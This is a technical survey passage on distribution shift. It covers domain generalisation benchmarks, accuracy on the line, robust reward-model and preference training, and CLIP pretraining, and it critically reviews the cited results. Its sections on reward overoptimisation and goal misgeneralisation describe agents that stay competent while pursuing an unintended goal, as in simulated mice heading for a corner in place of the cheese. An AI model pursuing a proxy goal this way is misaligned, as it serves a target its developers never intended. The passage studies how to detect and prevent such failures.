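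The difficulty of the test sets does not fully explain the low scores. On four datasets, Koh and colleagues also trained ERM on a mixture that included data from the test distribution. The worst-region score on FMoW rose from 32.3 to 48.6, and the score on GlobalWheat rose from 49.6 to 63.3. An ordinary model can therefore do well on both distributions if it is trained on examples of both. None of the three special methods came close to making up for the lack of examples from the test distribution.

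### Newer comparisons

The few newer results for IRM itself, such as those of Yoshida and Slavakis on PACS and VLCS, agree with this. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark, but covers neither IRM nor group DRO. Like DomainBed, it compares specialised methods with ERM, but it does so for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues tested eight specialised methods, trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains, and chose all settings by training-domain validation. They also trained an "oracle" model directly on the test domain to estimate what is achievable.

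| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and audio) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and audio) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 67.9 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, audio and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 75.2 |

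Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is true of the sentiment data but not of the kitchen videos, where the gain was 5 points, or the motor data, where it was 8. The bigger problem for a developer is that the best method differs between datasets. The method that came first on the kitchen videos came last on the motor data, slightly below ERM. One of the eight methods, JAT, trains its features so that another network cannot tell which domain they came from. It gained 3.2 points on the kitchen videos, 1 on the motor data and half a point on the sentiment data.

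Researchers still report improvements from new methods on the older benchmarks. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, handle changes in label frequency and appearance together, and report the best results so far on the usual datasets. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, also report gains on DomainBed, and attribute earlier disappointing results to requiring invariance across all training domains. If features must have the same distribution for each label in every training domain, each added domain adds a constraint, and the features can only lose information about the label. As they added training domains under a fixed training budget, accuracy on the hidden domain rose and then fell. They therefore require invariance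 only within subsets of similar domains.

The methods' developers made these comparisons themselves, and in 2020 a well-tuned ERM surpassed a generation of such results. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* also raises the possibility that recent gains may come from stronger pretrained networks rather than better methods.

### Accuracy on the line

DomainBed's finding that a better network helps more than a special training method is part of a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared many models and found that accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. This relationship held for variants of the image sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for FMoW and for iWildCam, across architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10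 and for Camelyon17.

Let $A_{\text{in}}(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on new examples from the training distribution and $A_{\text{out}}(f)$ its accuracy under the shift. Accuracy on the line means that, for all the models compared,

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}(f)) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so that going from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 51.

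If all models lie on such a line, a high score under shift may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that removes this effect. Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{out}}(f) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}(f)) + b\big).$$

Suppose $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.5$. The line then predicts 70 per cent accuracy under shift for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 90 per cent, and 79 per cent for one with 95 per cent. If the first model actually scores 75 per cent under shift and the second 78, the second is the better one to use, but only the first has positive effective robustness (5 points). DomainBed's averages do not distinguish effective robustness from accuracy under shift.

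### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

Accuracy on the line is good news for anyone using ERM, since gains in in-distribution accuracy carry over to new domains. It is also surprising, because models that rely more on a spurious correlation should do better in distribution and worse under shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose such models, and so are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

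A small calculation with the numbers from Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose the digit gives the right label 75 per cent of the time everywhere, and the colour 85 per cent of the time in training and $c$ per cent in the test domain. A model that follows the colour on a share $k$ of the images and the digit on the rest has accuracies of

$$A_{\text{in}} = 75 + 10k, \qquad A_{\text{out}} = 75 + (c - 75)k.$$

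If $c = 80$, both accuracies rise with $k$, so the models lie on a rising line. A method that removed the colour perfectly would have the lowest accuracy on both measures, and its effective robustness would be about zero. If $c = 10$, accuracy under shift falls from 75 to 10 as ordinary accuracy rises from 75 to 85, and the method that removes the colour is much more accurate under shift.

The line changes direction at $c = 75$, where the colour becomes less reliable than the digit, so this can happen without the correlation reversing. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition, that the non-causal correlations must be either reversed or sufficiently weakened in the test data. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary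 and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

The main defence of the existing benchmarks is that they resemble the shifts seen in practice. In their slides on WILDS, Koh and colleagues class Colored MNIST and Waterbirds as synthetic perturbations and PACS as a set of disparate data splits, and propose shifts to new hospitals, cameras and users instead. A benchmark chosen because correlations reverse in it ensures that an invariance method has something to gain, but it isn't evidence that such reversals are common. If reversals are rare, ERM is the sensible default, and a benchmark on which ERM wins leads practitioners to the right choice.

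Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy. But accuracy can fall because the test images look unfamiliar, even when the correlations the model relies on still hold, and invariance to a spurious feature would not help with that. Ye and colleagues found the same division when they compared algorithms on diversity shift and correlation shift. Algorithms that did well on one were of limited use on the other.

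A reversal can be rare on average and still do serious harm. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) recounts a case in which a model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on them would score very well on a test set of mostly treated patients but could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

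### Reversals inside the test sets

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such failures in existing benchmarks. They trained 710 to 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy across models. They used some models to find the subset and others to check it.

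On the full test sets, the two accuracies rose together. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset found in which the correlation was $-0.3$ or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a negative relation | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
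| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

In Terra Incognita, the camera-trap data in DomainBed, the correlation was 0.89 over all test images and $-0.77$ over a selected subset of 1,000. The images left out tended to resemble the training data, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected images included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. In the chest X-ray data, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region around the heart).

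A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues also tested control subsets. Random subsets showed the usual positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples showed almost none. They argue from this that their search did not merely collect difficult or mislabelled examples. Wrong labels could still explain some of the result, because a better model should disagree with a wrong label more often than a poor one does, which would also produce a negative correlation. Mislabelling might account for 6 per cent of PACS, but it is unlikely to account for three quarters of the chest X-rays.

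### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line and so fail their test. Colored MNIST is one of the few that pass, when the reversed domain is hidden. Hiding either of the other two domains tests very little, so DomainBed's average over all three dilutes the one informative result. Stanford HAI reports a general recommendation against relying on such averages.

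*Spawrious* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by inspecting how researchers built each dataset. Apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets contain no explicit spurious correlation between domain and label. In FMoW, label frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, so the training correlation does not reverse. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong spurious correlations, which performance on their worst groups reveals, but they have no unseen domain. Colored MNIST has both a strong spurious correlation and an unseen domain, but *Spawrious* considers it too simple to represent real backgrounds.

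CivilComments is a borderline case because whether it passes depends on which results a benchmark reports. Its full test set shows accuracy on the line, but nearly half of it shows the opposite, and ERM's accuracy on the worst demographic group is far below its average accuracy. Camelyon17 is also uncertain, since Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation there.

Whether a dataset passes the test depends on label noise and the training procedure as well as the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. With little noise, accuracy in training and under shift rose together, but with more noise the relation became negative. The calculation above suggests that this is because, without label noise, the digit predicts the label better than the colour does even in training. On a modified version of FMoW, noisy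 labels also made the relation negative, but stopping training before the network had memorised them made it positive again.

The defences can also struggle on passing datasets. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The defences beat ERM significantly only when the added correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than an ERM model trained without the added correlation.

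More varied data had a larger effect in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), which added another domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label in the new domain, as in most of the others, the methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on a typical one. Most of that gap closed when colour disagreed with the label in the new domain.

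Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find shifts that are real and can expose spurious features. These events change how data arise without anyone designing the change for a benchmark.

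## Robust and invariant training of reward models and agents

Developers also use DRO and invariant training when they teach language models from human preferences. Raters compare two responses to a prompt $x$, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred response, $y^+$, above the rejected one, $y^-$. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The developer then trains the language model, or policy, to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Distribution shift can come from new prompts or from users whose preferences differ from the raters'. Training the policy also causes shift, because its responses drift away from those the raters compared.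 The reward can then keep rising while the responses get worse, which is known as overoptimisation.

### A robust reward model

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, replace the average preference loss with a worst case around the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_r\ \max_{Q:\, d(Q,P) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right].$$

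They mainly use total variation distance, for which $\rho$ is the share of probability that the adversary can move. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the weights within distance $\rho$ of equal weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

In a batch of 16, each comparison starts with a weight of about 0.06. At $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary moves 0.2 of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest, raising its weight to 0.26. At $\rho = 0.4$, a single comparison has almost half the weight, and a rater may have labelled it incorrectly.

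The adversary can only reweight comparisons in the batch, so it cannot introduce unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Hu, Niu and colleagues' argument about error rates also applies here. The adversary does not change which reward model misorders the fewest pairs, so any improvement must come from how the changed loss affects training.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which combines several preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in four categories, including Chat-Hard and Reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over five runs for the smaller model, Gemma-2B.

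| Training | Gemma-2B, Chat-Hard | Gemma-2B, Reasoning | Gemma-2B, average | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 79.3 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.1$ | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 77.6 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.2$ | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 78.8 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 69.1 |
| Robust, $\rho = 1.0$ | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 66.4 |

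The best average gain on Gemma-2B was 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, and ordinary training did best on Mistral-7B. Mandal and colleagues emphasise the improvement in reasoning, including a rise from 47.7 to 71.1 per cent on one set of maths problems. But that figure comes from a single run at $\rho = 0.4$, and the average Reasoning score over five runs at that setting was well below that of ordinary training.

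It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test prompts were. Mandal and colleagues tested reward models on two further sets, HHH Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless responses) and MT-Bench (conversations), and repeated the training without parts of Unified-Feedback. When they left out a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the ordinary model scored 78.2 per cent on HHH Alignment, and the robust models scored between 74.1 and 80.6, depending on $\rho$. On MT-Bench, the robust models did worse than the ordinary one at every $\rho$, whether the training data lacked that dataset or one of chatbot conversations. Each result comes from a single run, but none suggests that robust training helps more as the shift grows.

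Mandal and colleagues train the policy against the same kind of adversary, which reweights prompts. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy rose from 66.9 to 68.1 per cent on HHH Alignment at $\rho = 0.1$, and from 59.9 to 61.6 on MT-Bench. They also made a robust version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In the preference loss, the reward for a response is a constant times $\log(p/p_0)$, where $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the response under the policy and under the model it started from. Robust DPO improved accuracy from 61.1 to at most 64.4 per cent on MT-Bench, and from 69.2 to at most 70.6 on HHH Alignment. The largest gain, from 60.9 to 64.5, was on held-out data from Unified-Feedback, where there was no distribution shift.

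Mandal and colleagues took the settings for both kinds of reward model training from earlier work and did not tune them, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But they tried six values of $\rho$ and identified the best from the test results, which gave the robust method six chances to beat a single baseline.

### When preferences change

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where users' preferences differ from the raters'. Its uncertainty set covers the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preference labels. One version, KLDPO, weights each comparison in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is its DPO loss and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. This spreads the extra weight over all the difficult comparisons, whereas a total variation uncertainty set puts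 it on the worst one. The other version, WDPO, approximates a Wasserstein ball by penalising losses that change quickly with the input.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, later proved a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ for the same methods, so the apparent need for extra data came from the earlier proof.

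Xu and colleagues simulated raters with a classifier that scores text for emotions. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that favoured fear over anger, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but deteriorated as the preferences moved, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In another experiment, they trained on pairs of qualities scored by a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested on five scores from the same model. The robust versions did better on all five. The changes in preference were controlled, but all the raters were simulated, and qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence probably overlap a good deal.

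They also trained Llama models of three sizes on preferences from that reward model and tested them on a public leaderboard of general abilities. The table compares DPO with the best KLDPO setting for following instructions.

| Score (%) | 1B, DPO | 1B, KLDPO | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 48 | 56 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 75 |
| Competition maths | 8 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
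| Multi-step reasoning | 35 | 32 | 36 | 35 | 44 | 36 |

Some of the gains are large, but the DPO baseline looks weak. The 8B DPO model scores 3 per cent in maths, below the 1B model's 8 per cent, so preference training probably damaged it. For the 1B model, Xu and colleagues guarded against this by also stopping DPO at its best point. KLDPO still followed instructions better, but scores on the other tasks differed by at most 3 points. The leaderboard also measures abilities rather than the preferences of a new population, so its results provide little evidence about the shift that KLDPO is meant to handle.

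DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so none of this deals with the drift caused by the policy. Sahu and Wells instead draw two new responses from the current policy at every step. They train the policy so that the change in the responses' relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards, using a robust loss for this regression. They report that this outperforms the earlier robust methods, including on the emotion and reward-model tests of Xu and colleagues. The policy always trains on its own recent responses, but the reward model still has to score them correctly.

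### Groups of raters

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, the adversary can be limited to changing the proportions of the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the worst group,

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. They use the group DRO weight update, with a correction for group size, and add the rater's group to the prompt. The policy can therefore give different answers to different groups and need not find one compromise.

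Ramesh and colleagues tested robust preference optimisation on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. With a squared loss instead of the logistic one, the robust version of Gemma-2B had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than the ordinary version. The two groups whose weights increased were already the worst before preference optimisation, which the researchers attribute to the pretrained model.

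The same five countries appear in training and testing, so this is a subpopulation shift. The experiment does not show how the model would treat people from a sixth country. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult, and that it can reduce average performance.

Group DRO can also go wrong when the group losses are noisy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for maths, coding and instruction following. Group DRO's adversary set each subject's share of the training. The subject with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and in most steps its lead was smaller than the noise. A brief jump in the coding loss raised coding's weight from 0.30 to 0.56,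 and the weight stayed high because group DRO adds up all past losses.

Chen and colleagues reduced these problems by clipping extreme losses and recalculating the weights from recent data. They also redefined the worst subject as the one furthest below its own best level, so that a consistently difficult subject does not dominate training. The modified method ranked first on most of the six benchmarks.

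### Hard passages within a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight parts of a response. They build on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), a variant of PPO that rewards individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. They split each response into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5 per cent. Such tokens often mark the start of a new reasoning step. The adversary reweights the spans within a chi-square or KL ball.

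They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 maths examples. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is the test closest to the training data.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500, harder maths | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| Robust, chi-square | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| Robust, KL | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

Splitting responses into spans seems to matter, because the chi-square version scored only 18.6 per cent on MATH-500 when it weighted whole responses. But the gains do not grow as the distribution shift increases. The largest gain is on GSM8K, while the gains on Spanish were only 0.8 to 1.6 points. DAPO, a recent method without a robust objective, gained almost as much on GSM8K (4.8 points) but lost 2 points on Spanish.

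On one coding benchmark, MBPP, the robust versions raised accuracy from RTO's 60.6 per cent to 69.0 and 70.2. But plain supervised training on the same data scored 69.4, so most of this gain makes up for RTO's weak baseline. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that RTO was not uniformly strong on code and that each result comes from a single training run.

### Domain-invariant reward models

Invariant training has a counterpart for reward models, though it uses a weaker kind of invariance than IRM. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, start with labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain, such as Korean. Their method, DIAL, trains a language model to turn each prompt and response into features $h$ that look alike in both domains. A linear layer computes the reward from these features,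 and a separate small network, the critic $c$, tries to tell the domains apart:

$$\min_{h,\,r}\ \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r, h) + \max_{c}\big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[c(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[c(h)] \big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss on the source data. A penalty stops the critic's output from changing too steeply, so the second term approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. DIAL is a form of domain adaptation, since it needs data from the target domain before deployment.

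Wu and Choudhury tested four transfers with Gemma-2B. The first three rows of the table show accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets or splits, and the last row shows Pearson's correlation with human scores.

| Source to target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
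| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

In transfer across languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. However, the foreign text was machine-translated from posts on the same English forums, so the topics and preferences were the same. The transfer from ten examples involves no change of distribution. In the hardest transfer, from fragments to essays, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap to a model trained on target labels. A simpler method, which also trains the model to reproduce the preferred source responses, did almost as well there by Pearson's correlation (0.57) and slightly better by rank correlation.

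That simpler method did worse than training on source labels alone in the other three transfers, by almost 10 points with ten examples. The weight on its extra term was probably badly tuned for those tasks, since setting it to zero would make the method the same as training on source labels alone.

DIAL can remove a spurious feature if the target data expose it. In one test, the model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. When the source lists contained four fruits and one other food, a model trained on source labels alone could learn "not a fruit", which is useless for a list of vegetables. That model often did no better than chance on other categories, while DIAL learned the right rule.

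Similar feature distributions do not guarantee that good responses in one domain have the same features as good responses in the other. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a source task with a vegetable among fruits and a target task with a fruit among vegetables. The network could give the majority items in one domain the same features as the odd items in the other. The feature distributions would then match and the source loss would be low, but the reward would be wrong in the target domain. They suggest using more varied target data to make such shortcuts harder.

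The method can also adapt a reward model as the policy changes during training. After each round of PPO, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's latest responses as the target domain and adapted the reward model to them. On a set of prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, this policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model. This is one of the few direct tests of distribution shift caused by the policy itself.

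### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only matched the intended one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to find cheese. The corner is a spurious cue, like the grass in photos of cows. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still finds its way to the corner and ignores the cheese.

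Let $V(\pi; \theta)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in maze $\theta$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Standard training maximises the average of $V$ over the training mazes. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of them, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and the two goals conflict in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mazes, training can return a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

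They propose minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward in the same maze:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta), \qquad \min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi; \theta).$$

This is DRO over all distributions of mazes, with performance measured against the best achievable result in each maze. The adversary therefore looks for mazes where another policy would do much better, such as those with the cheese away from the corner. Without the baseline, it could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach and no policy can do well.

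The guarantee is easy to prove if the agent can see the whole maze. Some policy is then optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes. The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce the mazes where the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct in them.

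### Minimax regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, and in another the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have more chests than keys, but test levels have more keys than chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the goals conflict from zero to 10 per cent, then measured average reward on 256 levels with such a conflict.

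Standard training on random levels failed in the corner and key worlds unless about 10 per cent of the levels were conflicting. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and collected plenty of the wrong reward on conflicting ones.

The regret methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. In the corner world, all of them worked when 1 per cent of levels were conflicting. The most successful, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best possible reward for each level, it worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of conflicting levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

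Developers rarely know the best possible reward on a level, so practical methods must estimate it, for example from the highest reward the agent has collected there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the key world. Agents rarely find a high reward in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best reward is too low and regret is underestimated. The regret methods also failed when training included no conflicting levels, unless the random changes to levels could create them.

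All agents used the same network and learning algorithm, and within each world they trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison with standard training looks reasonably fair. The test levels come from the same generator as the rare conflicting levels in training, so this is only a subpopulation shift whenever training includes any conflicting levels. Unlike group DRO, minimax regret doesn't need labels for the rare group, but the adversary still has to find it.

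It is easier to ensure that the reward is correct in a maze than in a conversation, because a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues caution that reward functions may be wrong in precisely the rare cases that the adversary seeks out.

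## How pretraining data affects robustness to new domains

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that handled several distribution shifts far better than earlier models. One test was ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy when moved from the original test set to ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost only 6. People do about equally well on both, so the drop is avoidable in principle, but years of research on training methods had not reduced it.

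CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images and their captions from the web, with a contrastive loss that moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task's labelled examples.

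### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness against a baseline of models trained on ImageNet.

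Earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues, ruled out the number of images alone as the explanation, since models trained on different amounts of the same data lie on the same line.

The effect of captions was harder to test because no dataset had both ImageNet's labels and natural captions for the same pictures. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. This text contains the label's name for 94 per cent of the images. They trained one model on the images and captions with CLIP's loss, and another with the same image network on the images and labels. On most of the shifts, the two kinds of model followed the same line, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the caption model the text network from OpenAI's CLIP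 raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used almost no language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

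Prompts made a large difference to accuracy, but in over a hundred experiments, they changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the choice of training images. If so, captions help only indirectly, by letting developers train on much more varied images without having to label them consistently.

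One weakness of the argument is that the ImageNet-Captions models were poor classifiers. The best one trained on the original text scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet, and trends among poor models may not continue among good ones. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, raise this objection and avoid it by using only 100 of the ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on 2.4 million images with ordinary labels, and its accuracy and robustness were comparable to those of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. This supports the view that captions aren't necessary, although the comparison somewhat favours their model, since all its training images were chosen for the 100 classes in the test.

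*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same kinds of image mixtures. Both became more robust as the mixtures became more varied, but the CLIP models were consistently more robust than the classifiers, possibly because captions carry more information than labels.

### Quantity and variety in fine-tuned models

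Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* that the quantity of pretraining data mattered most and its variety hardly mattered. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. Ramanujan's team pretrained networks on different sets of images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photographs from iWildCam, the camera-trap task in WILDS, and tested them on photographs from new cameras.

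Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave no more robustness than training from scratch. Pretraining on 25,000 gave a clear benefit, which kept growing up to the full 1.2 million. The level of detail in the labels mattered less than the number of images. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced effective robustness slightly, and pretraining with only five broad classes was still better than no pretraining.

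The content of the pretraining images mattered surprisingly little. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the task was to recognise animals. The number of classes also made no difference when the total number of images was fixed. But the images had to look roughly natural. Computer-generated fractals helped much less than the same number of photographs, while pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, matched photographs at 150,000 images and fell slightly behind at 1.2 million.

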